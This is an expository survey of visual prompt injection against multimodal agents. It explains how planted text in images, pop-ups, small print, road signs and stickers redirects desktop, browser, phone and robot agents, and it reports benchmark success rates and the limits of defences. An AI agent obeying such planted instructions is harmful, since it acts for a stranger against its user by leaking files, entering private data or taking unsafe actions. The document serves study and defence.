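# Prompt injection through small image regions in multimodal agents

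## How an agent reads a screen and how an image can carry commands

Visual prompt injection is an attack on AI systems that take actions based on images. Someone other than the user puts content into an image the system will process, and that content makes the system pursue a goal the user never set. The content may be an advertisement on a web page, a photo on a social network, a desktop wallpaper or a sign in front of a robot's camera. Usually the attacker controls only that part of the scene, called the attacker-controlled region, and cannot change the user's request or the system's settings.

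A multimodal agent is built around a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text. Software turns that text into clicks, keystrokes, commands, calls to other programs or robot movements, so a misread image can lead to a wrong action as well as a wrong caption. Prompt injection of all kinds, mostly by text, tops the 2026 risk list of the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) for the third year running. It would miss the top ten if OWASP ranked risks by recorded incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says security teams fight injection hard enough to keep clean exploits out of the public databases. That may be right, but a low incident count could also mean that attacks are rare.

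### From screenshot to action

*AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is a study of attacks on agents that operate a desktop computer. It starts with an ordinary task, in which a user asks the agent to install a small terminal program. While doing this, the agent opens a technical web page that includes a picture supplied by a stranger. The agent's software takes a screenshot, which might be 1920 by 1080 pixels.

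The screenshot is usually altered before it reaches the model. *MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which a screen parser first draws numbered boxes around the buttons, links and text fields and lists what each box holds. The screenshot is then resized, because most VLMs accept images only up to a certain size. For Claude models older than version 4.7, a 1920 by 1080 screenshot has to be reduced to 1456 by 819. The model gives click positions in the coordinates of the smaller image, and the agent's software must scale them back, so a click at (700, 400) belongs at about (923, 527) on the real screen. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* warns that using the wrong dimensions shifts every click.

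Resizing also affects attacks, because the attacker chooses pixels on the page but the model receives a resampled copy. Text survives resampling if it stays legible, but a pattern that depends on exact pixel values may be lost.

Next, an image encoder cuts the picture into a grid of equal squares and turns each square into a vector, which is a list of numbers. These vectors are the image tokens. The arithmetic is simplest in LLaVA-1.5, an open model common in research, whose encoder is a version of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. LLaVA-1.5 works on an image of 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into squares 14 pixels wide:

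$$\frac{336}{14} = 24, \qquad 24 \times 24 = 576 \text{ image tokens}$$

An attacker-controlled region that covers a seventh of this image has the area of about 82 squares, but its edges will seldom line up with the grid. A square region that size is roughly 127 pixels wide, so it touches 100 grid squares and completely fills only 64 to 81 of them, depending on where it sits. The squares along its border also contain pixels the attacker doesn't control.

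An adapter then maps the image tokens into the space that the language model uses for words. In the notation of *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024), the model's full input is

$$X = [E_A; E_T]$$

where $E_A$ holds the 576 adapted image tokens, $E_T$ holds the tokens of the written prompt, and the semicolon means that one list follows the other. The language model receives a single sequence. Nothing in it marks the stranger's 82 tokens as different in standing from the other 494. (Which visual content ends up in which token is a separate and much harder question.)

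By current standards, 576 tokens is a small number. LLaVA-NeXT, the successor model, splits a large image into several views, and *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) reports a configuration with up to five views and 2,880 tokens. The number of squares per token also varies. InternVL3.5 starts from a 32 by 32 grid and merges each block of four squares into one token, which leaves 256, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026). Commercial models can use many more tokens. Recent Claude models use one token for each block of 28 by 28 pixels and accept up to 4,784 tokens per image, according to Anthropic's developer guide, *Vision*. A 1920 by 1080 screenshot takes 2,691 tokens, and a seventh of that screen takes about 384. OpenAI uses squares of 32 pixels, allows up to 30,000 per image for GPT-6 Astra, and advises developers to send screenshots at original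 resolution when an agent has to operate a computer. Higher resolution keeps small print legible to the model, which helps the agent do its ordinary work and presumably also helps anyone who plants commands in small print on a page.

The language model now writes its answer, typically some reasoning about the screen, a plan and a next action. An action parser searches this text for instructions in a fixed format, such as a click with coordinates or a key to press, and passes them to the operating system. The screen changes, the software takes another screenshot, and the loop starts again. Liu and colleagues write one turn of it in three steps:

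$$y_t = M(I_t \oplus_\Omega \delta,\; b,\; h_t), \qquad a_t = P(y_t), \qquad E_{t+1} = T(E_t, a_t)$$

$I_t$ is the screenshot at turn $t$, $\Omega$ is the region the attacker controls, and $\delta$ is the content the attacker puts there. The operator $\oplus_\Omega$ places that content in that region of the screenshot. The model $M$ receives the altered screenshot, the user's harmless task $b$ and the history $h_t$ of earlier turns, and produces the text $y_t$. The parser $P$ turns this text into an action $a_t$. The transition function $T$ describes how the action changes the environment (the computer's files, settings and running programs) from state $E_t$ to state $E_{t+1}$.

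The attacker controls only $\delta$ among these symbols. For an attack to do damage, the planted content must change the model's text, the parser must accept that text, and the resulting action must work on the machine. The attack can fail at any of these steps, for example if the model writes a malformed command or the wrong window has keyboard focus. The history term can help the attacker. It carries what happened at one turn into the next, so a single bad turn can have effects after the picture has scrolled out of view.

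### Instructions and data in one stream

The term "prompt injection", which dates from 2022, covers attacks in which text from a less trusted source overrides the instructions of a more trusted one. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies these attacks by who carries them out. In direct prompt injection, the system's main user types instructions meant to override the application developer's. In indirect prompt injection, a third party who doesn't interact with the system alters something it will take in, such as a web page or a document. The main user is then often the victim. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter whose software asks a language model to score CVs. One candidate's CV includes a line, hidden from the recruiter, that tells the model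 to approve it. Visual prompt injection is the same kind of attack, with the instructions carried in an image.

A model that obeys commands in a CV has a weakness similar to one that developers have largely fixed in older software. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Developers prevent this by sending commands and form entries separately, so that the database can never treat an entry as a command. David C argues that this fix can't be applied to language models, because inside the model there is only a sequence of tokens and a prediction of the next one. Developers do wrap outside content in labels that mark it as data, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) classes such labels as useful engineering that falls short of a hard security boundary.

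Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) provide some direct evidence in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that the labels are weak. They trained small classifiers, called probes, on the internal states of language models. The training texts were identical except for the label around them (user, tool output, the model's own reasoning and so on), so the probes could learn only what the label does inside the model. They then tested the probes on an ordinary conversation about gardening. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as "reasoning" under their correct labels, 83% with all labels removed, and 85% with the whole conversation labelled as user text. The scores depended on how the text sounded, and the label made almost no difference. This role confusion also correlated with real failures. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where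 the probes measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most.

These measurements concern text, and image tokens may behave differently. Screenshots seem, if anything, harder to protect, because a label can at best mark the whole image as outside content, and that image contains the user's own documents and the browser's warnings as well as the stranger's picture. An agent that ignored all of it could not do its job. Filters that scan text for suspicious phrases will also miss words inside a picture unless something transcribes them first.

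There is disagreement about whether this confusion between instructions and data can be fixed. David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be mostly eliminated, as SQL injection has been, and recommends that developers limit the damage instead. The 2026 survey treats real separation of instructions and data as an open research problem, with proposals such as marking regions of the input that can inform the model but cannot authorise an action.

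Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, though news reports often conflate them. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to produce output that its developer has forbidden. In the attacks that matter for agents, the user is innocent and an outsider redirects the agent. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes direct injection, where the end user is the attacker, from indirect injection, where the attacker is whoever supplies the outside content. The categories overlap. NIST counts jailbreaks among direct attacks and notes that an indirect attack may use jailbreaking techniques. The difference still matters in practice because an instruction planted in an image may ask for something ordinary, such as copying a file, and training a model to refuse dangerous requests does little to stop it from following such an instruction.

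### Patches, access and success rates

The word "patch" has two unrelated meanings in this literature. Engineers who build VLMs use it for the small squares of the grid, as Anthropic and OpenAI do in their documentation. Security researchers use it for an adversarial patch, a region whose pixels someone has computed to change a model's output. An adversarial patch on a screenshot normally spans dozens or hundreds of the engineers' patches. Calling the small ones squares helps avoid confusion.

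How an attacker computes such a region depends on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can work out how changing each pixel would change the output. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and look at the answers. NIST also recognises grey-box cases, where the attacker has partial knowledge. Anyone can write readable words on a picture without such access, or even without knowing which model will process it. Computing a pattern requires much more access. Liu and colleagues prepared a separate pattern for each model they attacked, using that same model, which is about as favourable to the attacker as a test can be. Access to a different model may sometimes be enough, because some attacks also work on models other than the one they were developed on. NIST points out that attackers can therefore use freely downloadable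 models to practise attacks on closed ones.

Most studies report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker's stated goal was met. This rate depends on how the study defines that goal. Liu and colleagues ran 600 cases and got a rate of 84.5% when the model only had to produce the attacker's target text, 47.0% when the parser had to accept it as the intended action, and 20.3% when the computer's state had to change. If three groups had each published one of these rates, a reader would have concluded that they had found very different levels of danger.

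Studies sometimes count different things. Chhabra and colleagues cite a finding that 94.4% of leading agents were vulnerable to prompt injection. That is a share of agents, not attempts, so an agent that fails once in fifty tries could count as vulnerable. When a defence is tested only against attacks that take no account of it, a low success rate is weak evidence that it would stop an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. Chhabra and colleagues report that adaptive attacks reached success rates of 50% against eight defences built to stop indirect injection. Comparisons within one study are usually sound, but before comparing percentages across studies, a reader needs to check what the attacker controlled, what access the attacker had and what counted as success.

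### A short history

Image attacks are older than agents. In 2017, researchers at Google printed a sticker, called an adversarial patch, that made image classifiers report a toaster when it was placed beside a banana. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI found that CLIP mistook an apple for an iPod when the apple had a paper label reading "iPod". This is a typographic attack, in which readable text makes a model misjudge what an image shows. Both attacks changed what a model recognized but didn't give it commands, because classifiers don't follow instructions. Commands became a threat with language models that could call other software. Ye and colleagues trace the hijacking of agents through outside content to work by Abdelnabi and colleagues in 2023. That same year, Bailey and colleagues computed images that made a tool-using model issue harmful calls, such as sending private data by email. They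 fed the altered images directly to the model. In 2025, Aichberger and colleagues instead put the altered image somewhere a stranger can reach, in a picture on a screen that the agent captures while doing another task.

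## Words in a scene that mislead models and robots

The label that made CLIP mistake an apple for an iPod was false evidence about what the picture showed. A line of text that tells an agent to email a file is instead an instruction, and it does harm only if the agent treats a stranger's request as its user's. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) sorts earlier studies by this distinction. In some, the planted words change a model's answer to a question about the image, and in others they replace the question with a different task.

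It is harder to train a model to resist false information written in a scene than to resist written commands. Users rarely want a model to obey commands it finds in images, so developers can teach it to ignore them. But people show models menus, error messages and street signs to have them read, so developers can't teach a model to ignore written information as well.

### A sign that informs and orders

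A road sign can be both an instruction and a piece of information. A roadworks sign that tells drivers to turn right also tells them that the way ahead is closed. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) put the same words into three driving scenes. In one, the sign directs the car around a roadblock. In another, it belongs to a car park and is irrelevant to the trip. In the last, someone has put it up to send the car off a cliff.

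Because the wording is identical, the agent can't use it to decide what to do. One test is to ask what the agent would do if it treated the words only as information, not as a command. A car taking its user to the station would still turn at the roadblock, because turning is now the best way to get there, but it would not turn toward a visible cliff. An order to email a file gives the car no such reason, so a car that emails the file is obeying the order. However, an observer can't tell whether an agent that follows a detour sign is obeying it or drawing a sensible conclusion from it.

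Chang and colleagues sort signs by their consequences instead. They write $A(I_u, I_v)$ for the plan an agent makes from the user's instruction $I_u$ and the sign's instruction $I_v$, and call the sign helpful if

$$A(I_u, I_v) \models C_{\text{safe}}$$

which means that the plan satisfies a set of safety constraints. A sign is misleading if the plan breaks those constraints or departs from the user's instruction. Taken literally, the two definitions overlap, since a detour around a roadblock is safe and also departs from the route the user asked for. In practice the researchers wrote signs of both sorts and checked them by hand.

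The tests covered seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 250 photo-editing cases and 100 household-robot cases. A sign succeeded if the agent's plan was closer to the sign's goal than to the user's. Plain signs often influenced fewer than 10% of plans, even in models that read text well. The agents also ignored useful notices, such as a warning that a microwave was out of order, so a low attack success rate can come from an agent that gives too little attention to its surroundings. Models with better spatial perception responded to signs more, but they followed harmful ones more readily than helpful ones.

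### From one apple to 1,162 photographs

CLIP has two encoders, one that turns an image into a vector and one that turns a phrase into a vector. Training on 400 million captioned images gave a picture and its own caption similar vectors. To classify an image $I$, a program supplies a list of phrases $t_c$, such as "a photo of an apple", and picks the one whose vector points most nearly the same way as the image's:

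$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_c \frac{f(I)\cdot g(t_c)}{\|f(I)\|\,\|g(t_c)\|}$$

Here $f$ is the image encoder and $g$ is the text encoder. Everything in the picture, including any writing, affects the single vector $f(I)$. The apple moves that vector toward the phrase about apples, while the label moves it toward the phrase about iPods, and the label's effect can be stronger.

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) credits Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with noticing that the model was learning to read and proposing the attack. The word "pizza" made CLIP label a dog as a pizza, and dollar signs made it label a poodle as a piggy bank, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*. Dollar signs don't spell "piggy bank", so the effect goes beyond matching letters to a label. Later researchers traced the effect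 to particular attention heads inside CLIP, which defenders could then switch off.

The apple test was a little unfair because the usual list of phrases has no entry for an apple with a label stuck to it. CLIP makes considerably fewer of these mistakes when the list includes more careful descriptions.

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) introduced a collection of photos large enough to measure how common the problem is. Nine people with different smartphones photographed objects, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. The 1,162 photos cover 660 objects and 206 words or short phrases. The researchers also made two altered copies of each photo, one with the writing painted over in the note's own colour and one with the word put back in a digital typeface. Only the writing differs between the blank note and the written one, so any drop in a model's accuracy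 must come from the writing.

Each model had to choose between the name of the object and the word on the note, so guessing would score 50%. Across 99 models, accuracy fell by an average of 26 percentage points with handwritten words and 36 points with digital ones. These are CLIP-type models, which don't generate text, so the 26-point average doesn't describe the models that run agents. Westerhoff and colleagues call the 99 models "vision-language models", and other papers repeat the 26-point figure under that name.

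The same study tested 12 models that do produce text, with widely varying results. LLaVA's encoder, tested alone, fell from 99.2% to 33.9%, choosing the word on the note about two times in three. LLaVA models with that encoder did better, scoring 58.4% with 7 billion parameters and 84.9% with 34 billion. GPT-4o lost only 2.7 points and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 8.2. A stronger language model seems to partly compensate for an easily misled encoder, but size alone doesn't guarantee this. Llama 3.2 Vision, with 90 billion parameters, scored 71.0%. Replacing LLaVA's encoder with a more robust one brought no clear gain in a preliminary test, and the model's general performance fell.

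Encoders that process images in finer detail may be easier to mislead. Two encoders of the same type, trained on the same data, had accuracies of 74.7% when they divided the image into squares 32 pixels wide and 69.2% with squares 16 pixels wide. Smaller squares presumably make handwriting easier to read. Accuracy also fell as the handwritten note took up more of the picture.

By 2026, SCAM was almost too easy to be a useful test of newer models. Lu and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-mini answered 99.1% of its handwritten cases correctly. The same model scored 86.8% on SceneTAP, a set in which another model plans text to suit the scene, and 54.8% on a set in which a model writes misleading text for each image. InternVL3.5, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scored 78.7%, 59.3% and 4.5% on the same three sets. Some of these errors would have happened without any attack, but probably not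 many, since two other open models averaged 88.9% on clean versions of 600 images drawn equally from the three sets. A random word on a sticky note gives a model little reason to change its answer, so a good score on SCAM is weak evidence that the model would resist plausible misleading text.

### Reading the words and acting on them

Lu and colleagues used those 600 images to test which property of the planted text misleads models. With the text intact, the two models scored 57.1% on average. Changing its appearance, such as by using a new typeface or adding blur, raised the score to 64.6%. Altering or removing its meaning raised it to 86.6%, close to the score on clean images. In a second experiment with 1,810 images, words unrelated to the question had little influence, whether or not they fitted the picture. The planted text thus acted as evidence about the question, unlike a command,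 which doesn't need to relate to the question. For example, if someone asks a model for the colour of a cloth, a colour word can cause a wrong answer much more easily than a word for something else in the room.

That experiment changed the words' appearance only mildly, leaving them legible. Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, made text hard or impossible to read. They took 1,000 prompts from SALAD-Bench, a collection of harmful requests, many of them wrapped in known jailbreaks. They gave each prompt to four models as ordinary text and then as a picture of the text, with a neutral instruction to follow the text in the image. A trial counted as a success if GPT-4o classified the model's response as complying with the harmful request. The experiment tests jailbreaking, so it is only indirectly relevant to agents that come across a stranger's text.

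| Model | Request as text | Request as image, highest rate at any font size | Request as image, smallest font |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 7.7% | 0.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 21.6% | 1.2% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 85.0% | 75.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 48.9% | 48.2% | 23.9% |

In these figures, GPT-4o and Claude complied much less often when the request came as a picture, although researchers have often described images as a way around safety training that developers did mostly on text. Part of the gap comes from the choice of prompts. Nearly a quarter of them contained strings that an algorithm had computed to break a model's refusals, and such strings depend on how a model splits up typed text. These prompts worked on GPT-4o in 76.4% of cases as text and in 4.9% as images. Without them, the gap for GPT-4o is smaller, with rates of roughly 23% for text and 8% for images.

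The researchers tested twelve font sizes from 6 to 28 pixels. The attack's success rate rose steeply over the smallest few sizes and then levelled off, as one would expect if the model only has to be able to read the words. Moderate blur changed the rate little, but heavy blur cut it from 74.5% to 26.7% for Mistral and from 18.0% to 0.7% for Claude. Tilting the text by 30 degrees roughly halved the rate for both of these models and did not change it for GPT-4o.

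Balakrishnan and colleagues wanted a single number that would predict all this. They used two separate models that, like CLIP, turn text and images into comparable vectors, and measured the distance between a prompt $p$ and its picture $I$:

$$d(p,I) = \left\| \frac{f(I)}{\|f(I)\|} - \frac{g(p)}{\|g(p)\|} \right\|_2$$

Both vectors have length one, so $d^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. The distance is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction and about 1.41 when they are unrelated. With one of the two embedding models, the average distance fell from 1.265 at the smallest font size to 1.090 at the largest, so the cosine rose from about 0.20 to 0.41. In all four target models, attack success tended to be higher at font sizes with shorter distances, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.93.

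Those correlations are strong, but each is based on twelve averages, and much of the change happens where the text stops being legible. Past that point, the distance keeps shrinking while success stays flat. The measure also fails to rank different kinds of request by how often they succeed. Prompts from the automated tool GPTFuzz had the shortest average distance of any group, yet none of them worked on GPT-4o as images. Prompts from another tool, TAP, had a longer average distance and worked 38.4% of the time. Embedding distance seems to track whether a model can read the words, but to be a poor predictor of whether it will do what they ask.

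A model and a person can also read different words in the same place. For *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) made 300 images in which two phrases occupy the same letter positions, one in thin sharp outlines and the other in soft shading. Ten people read both phrases completely in 96.0% of the images. Six models from the GPT-5.6, Gemini 3 and Claude families read the outlined phrase in 80.3% to 99.7% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt, but none got the shaded phrase right more than 1% of the time. Telling the models exactly how the two layers worked barely helped. When told that a second phrase existed, the Gemini models often supplied one, but it was nearly always wrong.

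When the researchers shrank the images from 512 to 64 pixels a side, the result reversed. The outlines were no longer visible to anyone, and the models read the shaded phrase in 93.7% to 100% of cases. The models could therefore read the shading, but at full size the sharp outlines seem to have kept them from doing so. The study covers one style of lettering and includes none of the labs' strongest models. Still, it suggests that a person or machine that checks a picture at one size may be wrong to assume that a model will read the same text at another.

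### Wrong objects and wrong turns

In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) tested whether a label that makes a model answer wrongly about a photo could also make a household robot pick up the wrong object. They ran the robot in Habitat, a simulator of furnished homes, where it had to find a named object, carry it to a given place and put it down. The attacker put up a sticker with that object's name on it. The sticker contained no instructions, and the user's goal never changed.

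The robot's software used CLIP to compare each object it saw with the user's request. If the cosine similarity passed 0.28, the software marked that object as the target on a three-dimensional map of the home. Ordinary objects scored between 0.17 and 0.25 and real targets between 0.28 and 0.30, so the threshold worked well until a written name scored as high as the real object. The software didn't check the map entry again. In several runs, the robot saw the sticker, wandered for several seconds, and came back to collect it.

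The attack succeeded in 40 of 59 trials, or 67.8%. In 37 of the 40, the robot picked up the sticker. In the other three, it picked up an object in front of the sticker, a knife each time. The 59 trials come from a pool of 1,199. Iranmanesh and Liu excluded the rest because the robot failed at them before the final step even with no attacker present, which would have made the cause of any failure unclear. That was a sound choice, but it means the result applies only to the 5% of tasks that this robot could complete or nearly complete.

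Two features of the set-up limit how far the results apply to real homes. The original robot software didn't use CLIP and was immune to written labels, so the researchers added CLIP to stand in for other robots that do rely on it. The simulator also lets a robot grasp anything close enough, without modelling contact, whereas a real gripper might fail to lift a sticker. The experiment shows how one misreading can persist in a robot's memory and affect everything it does afterwards, but it doesn't establish how often that would happen in a real kitchen.

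*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) used a real vehicle, simulated drones and photos of real streets. The attacker could not see inside the model but knew its task and standing instructions, could query it, and searched for signs that worked. The study used more than a hundred images. In the landing task, a drone's model chose between an empty roof and a crowded one. In the tracking task, a model looked for a particular police car, and in the driving task it chose a car's next move. In the test with the real vehicle, a small robot car faced an obstacle and should have stopped. A trial succeeded if the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The table gives success rates on images not used to design the signs.

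| Task | Source of images | GPT-4o without sign | GPT-4o with sign | InternVL2.5 without sign | InternVL2.5 with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | Simulator | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Car tracking | Simulator | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | Real street photos, sign added digitally | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car | Real camera, printed sign | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |

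With the printed sign in a second position, the robot car's rates were 92.5% for GPT-4o and 42.1% for InternVL2.5. InternVL2.5 mistakenly gave the attacker's answer in a third of the driving images even without a sign, so the sign added only about 18 points. The researchers also ran the landing task as a continuous simulated flight. The drone always chose the safe roof when there was no sign, but flew to the dangerous one in 92% of runs with the sign.

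Several of the signs worked as evidence, although the paper's title refers to hijacking commands. The sign in the tracking task falsely labeled a civilian car, much like the label on the apple, and the sign in the simulated flight made a false claim about a roof. The robot car's sign gave an order, but GPT-4o's written reasoning noted the obstacle and the risk of a crash, then cited the sign as a reason to think that moving forward was safe. If that reasoning reflects what happened inside the model, GPT-4o treated the order as evidence.

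These rates are far above the 10% or less that Chang and colleagues often saw with plain signs, and two differences between the experiments could explain the gap. Burbano and colleagues searched for effective signs, and they note that an ordinary hand-held one sometimes failed. Their models also had to decide what to do from the scene itself, whereas Chang and colleagues gave each agent an explicit request that the sign contradicted. A robot with explicit instructions may be harder to divert than one that must work out what to do from the scene, but nobody has yet tested this with the same signs and models.

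Planted text can also do harm without changing a decision. Han, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, looked for readable text that makes a robot's model reason at length before acting. On 3,000 road images and three models, every text in their final set caused a delay, and in the worst case the model took 6.96 times as long as usual. Printed text made responses take up to 4.74 times as long. Developers normally cap the length of a model's output, which also limits the delay, but one text made the model used in the search reach that cap.

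## Readable instructions on an agent's screen

The stickers and road signs in the robot experiments often worked as false evidence. On a computer or phone screen, an attacker has room to write whole sentences telling the agent what to do, and the agent's screenshot captures them along with the rest of the page.

### Who can write there

Attackers can reach some parts of a screen much more easily than others. Anyone with an address or phone number can send an email or text message, while posting a review, comment or profile text requires an account. Attackers can buy advertisements or, as Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) note in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, inject scripts into a poorly protected site. The site's operator controls privacy policies, form fields and pre-ticked boxes, so an attacker has to own the site or break into it. Genuine system dialogs come from software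 on the device, but a web page can imitate them, and an agent that sees only pixels may have little evidence to tell them apart.

Many browser agents give the model both a screenshot and the page's HTML code, or a text outline of its buttons and links called the accessibility tree. A sentence on the page can reach the model twice, once as an image and once as text. Some of the best-known results combine the image and text routes, so it is hard to say how much of the danger comes from images.

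### Pop-ups and small print

Zhang and colleagues added clickable pop-ups to 50 desktop tasks and 72 web tasks and tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When a pop-up was on the screen, the agents clicked it 86% of the time on average. Nothing happened after a click, so the study measured how often agents were distracted but not the harm a click could cause.

The 86% figure also depends on the attacker knowing what the user asked for, because each pop-up was made to look like part of the user's task. When the attacker had to guess the task from the rest of the screen, the click rate fell from 93.3% to 53.9% for a desktop agent that saw only screenshots, and from 62.1% to 8.0% for a web agent that also received a text outline. The pop-ups contained instructions, but they also seem to have relied on false evidence, since they worked best when clicking looked like the next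 step in the task.

Small print can also give an agent a pretext for following commands. In *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built six manipulated versions of each of 39 tasks from 19 real websites. In one version, a privacy policy popped up with commands buried in its text and a plausible reason for collecting data that the task didn't need. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out the buried command, for instance by opening a phishing page and entering private details. The success rate was 74.4% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 66.7% against GPT-4o and 41.0% against Gemini 2.0 Flash. It was only 17.9% against OpenAI's Operator, a commercial agent, but Operator also finished fewer than half of these tasks.

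Chen, Ma and colleagues attribute this to people skipping the small print while agents give every visible word similar weight. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't isolate this effect, and the pretext may matter as much as the print size. When a form asked for irrelevant private data without giving a reason, GPT-4o supplied the data in 23.1% of cases, about a third of its small-print rate. Claude supplied the data in 76.9% of cases, so it apparently didn't need a pretext.

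The same study tested 39 people on the same pages. All but one accepted the malicious policy, and 35 then entered the private data. The researchers conclude that human oversight may not catch such attacks. But the participants were doing the tasks themselves, and someone whose only job is to watch an agent might be more alert.

Agents also left a pre-ticked paid subscription in place in 74% to 100% of cases. The page needs no instruction to cause this, because an agent that does only what it was asked will leave the box ticked. The paper doesn't make clear whether people do better, because it gives their failure rate as 35.9% in its text and 76.9% in its table.

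### VPI-Bench

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents would complete an entire harmful task, a bigger step than clicking a pop-up. Its 306 web pages imitated Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, a Messenger chat and an email inbox. Each page carried a visible instruction, such as to upload a private document, delete a file or send a message. The instruction appeared in a form a stranger could plausibly use, as a pop-up advertisement on the first three sites, a chat message on Messenger and an email in the inbox. The attacker knew neither the user's request nor how the agent worked.

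The study tested computer-use agents, which could operate the whole machine, including its files and command line, and browser-use agents, which could work only on the web. Three language models read the record of each run and voted on whether the agent had attempted the harmful task and whether it had completed it. Their majority vote on completion matched human labels 95% of the time. The table gives completion rates for some of the agents, averaged over three runs.

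| Platform | Sonnet 3.7, computer-use | Sonnet 3.5, computer-use | Sonnet 3.7, browser-use | GPT-5, browser-use | DeepSeek-V3, browser-use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 31.7% | 4.4% | 100.0% | 96.5% | 79.0% |
| Booking.com | 36.7% | 12.2% | 98.3% | 84.2% | 75.4% |
| BBC News | 16.7% | 0.0% | 96.5% | 96.5% | 82.5% |
| Messenger | 46.2% | 51.3% | 16.7% | 76.7% | 70.0% |
| Email | 37.2% | 44.9% | 36.7% | 50.0% | 41.7% |

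The most quoted figures from this study are its highest, 51% for computer-use agents and 100% for browser-use agents. The 51% comes from Sonnet 3.5 on Messenger, which had the fewest pages of any platform, about 23 of 306. Those pages were split between the two kinds of agent, and the percentages are consistent with only 13 pages run three times each. The same model completed none of the attacks on the BBC site.

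The browser-use column for DeepSeek-V3 shows that these results are far from a pure test of vision. DeepSeek-V3 accepts only text, yet it completed 75% to 83% of the pop-up attacks. It must have read the planted text in the page's code, where Cao and colleagues say it was available to browser-use agents. The other browser-use models could have read it there too.

Sonnet 3.7 completed every attack on the Amazon pages as a browser-use agent and fewer than a third as a computer-use agent. Cao and colleagues attribute the gap to protections that Anthropic builds into its computer-use system. Those protections may explain part of the gap, but the two agents were also tested on different pages, with different harmful tasks and different access to the page's text. Adding a general warning about injection to the system prompt had no consistent effect on either kind of agent.

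One comparison in the study is cleaner because it changed only the user's request. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the planted task in 96.7% of cases when the user asked it to reply to emails, and in 16.7% when the user asked it to summarise them. Replying already involves writing and sending messages, so one more message looks like part of the job. The pop-up study found the same dependence on the user's request when the attacker no longer had access to it.

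### Posts and alerts on a phone

Phone agents often encounter text written by strangers, in reviews, chats and notifications. In *MIRAGE*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with 96 screenshots from ten apps, including Amazon, WhatsApp and TikTok. They used software to replace some of the user-written text with text meant to lure an agent into a particular action, rendered in the app's own style, which produced 1,111 altered screenshots. Five models each received a screenshot and a harmless request, and had to name the next action. An attack succeeded if the model named the action the attacker wanted.

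Success rates ranged from 23.0% for the largest Qwen3-VL model tested to 30.2% for GPT-4o-mini. They varied much more with the action the attacker wanted than with the model. Attacks seeking actions that ordinary content often invites, such as waiting or opening a link, succeeded up to 88% of the time, while those seeking long presses or text entry rarely did. The study has no baseline on clean screenshots, so some of these successes may be ordinary mistakes, such as an agent missing its intended item on a crowded page and tapping the attacker's instead.

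Surprisingly, how natural an altered screenshot looked was almost unrelated to how many agents it fooled. Guo and colleagues had a language model rate the naturalness of 200 screenshots, and the ratings had a correlation of −0.03 with the share of agents each screenshot fooled. They conclude that a filter for badly faked content would catch a representative sample of the attacks, not the dangerous ones in particular.

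That zero should be treated with some care because the ratings were noisy, and noise pulls any correlation toward zero. Three human raters agreed with each other only weakly, and the language model's ratings had a correlation of just 0.29 with theirs. The pipeline had also already rejected the worst fakes, so the study didn't cover the full range from crude to perfect. Still, a separate trial supports the practical conclusion. A small model asked to spot altered screenshots flagged 58.7% of them, but it also flagged 36.5% of the genuine ones, which would make it useless as a filter on a working phone.

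*MIRAGE* tests only the agent's next action. *GhostEI-Bench* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) let agents continue working on emulated Android phones with working apps while pop-up windows and fake text messages appeared. GPT-5 fell for 16.4% of the attacks, and most other models fell for 40% to 56%. These rates exclude cases in which the agent failed because it wasn't capable enough, which is reasonable but makes the rates higher. Across all 110 cases, GPT-5 was fully or partly deceived in 12, or 10.9%. In 24 of the 110 cases, the user made the harmful request, so the totals don't measure injection alone.

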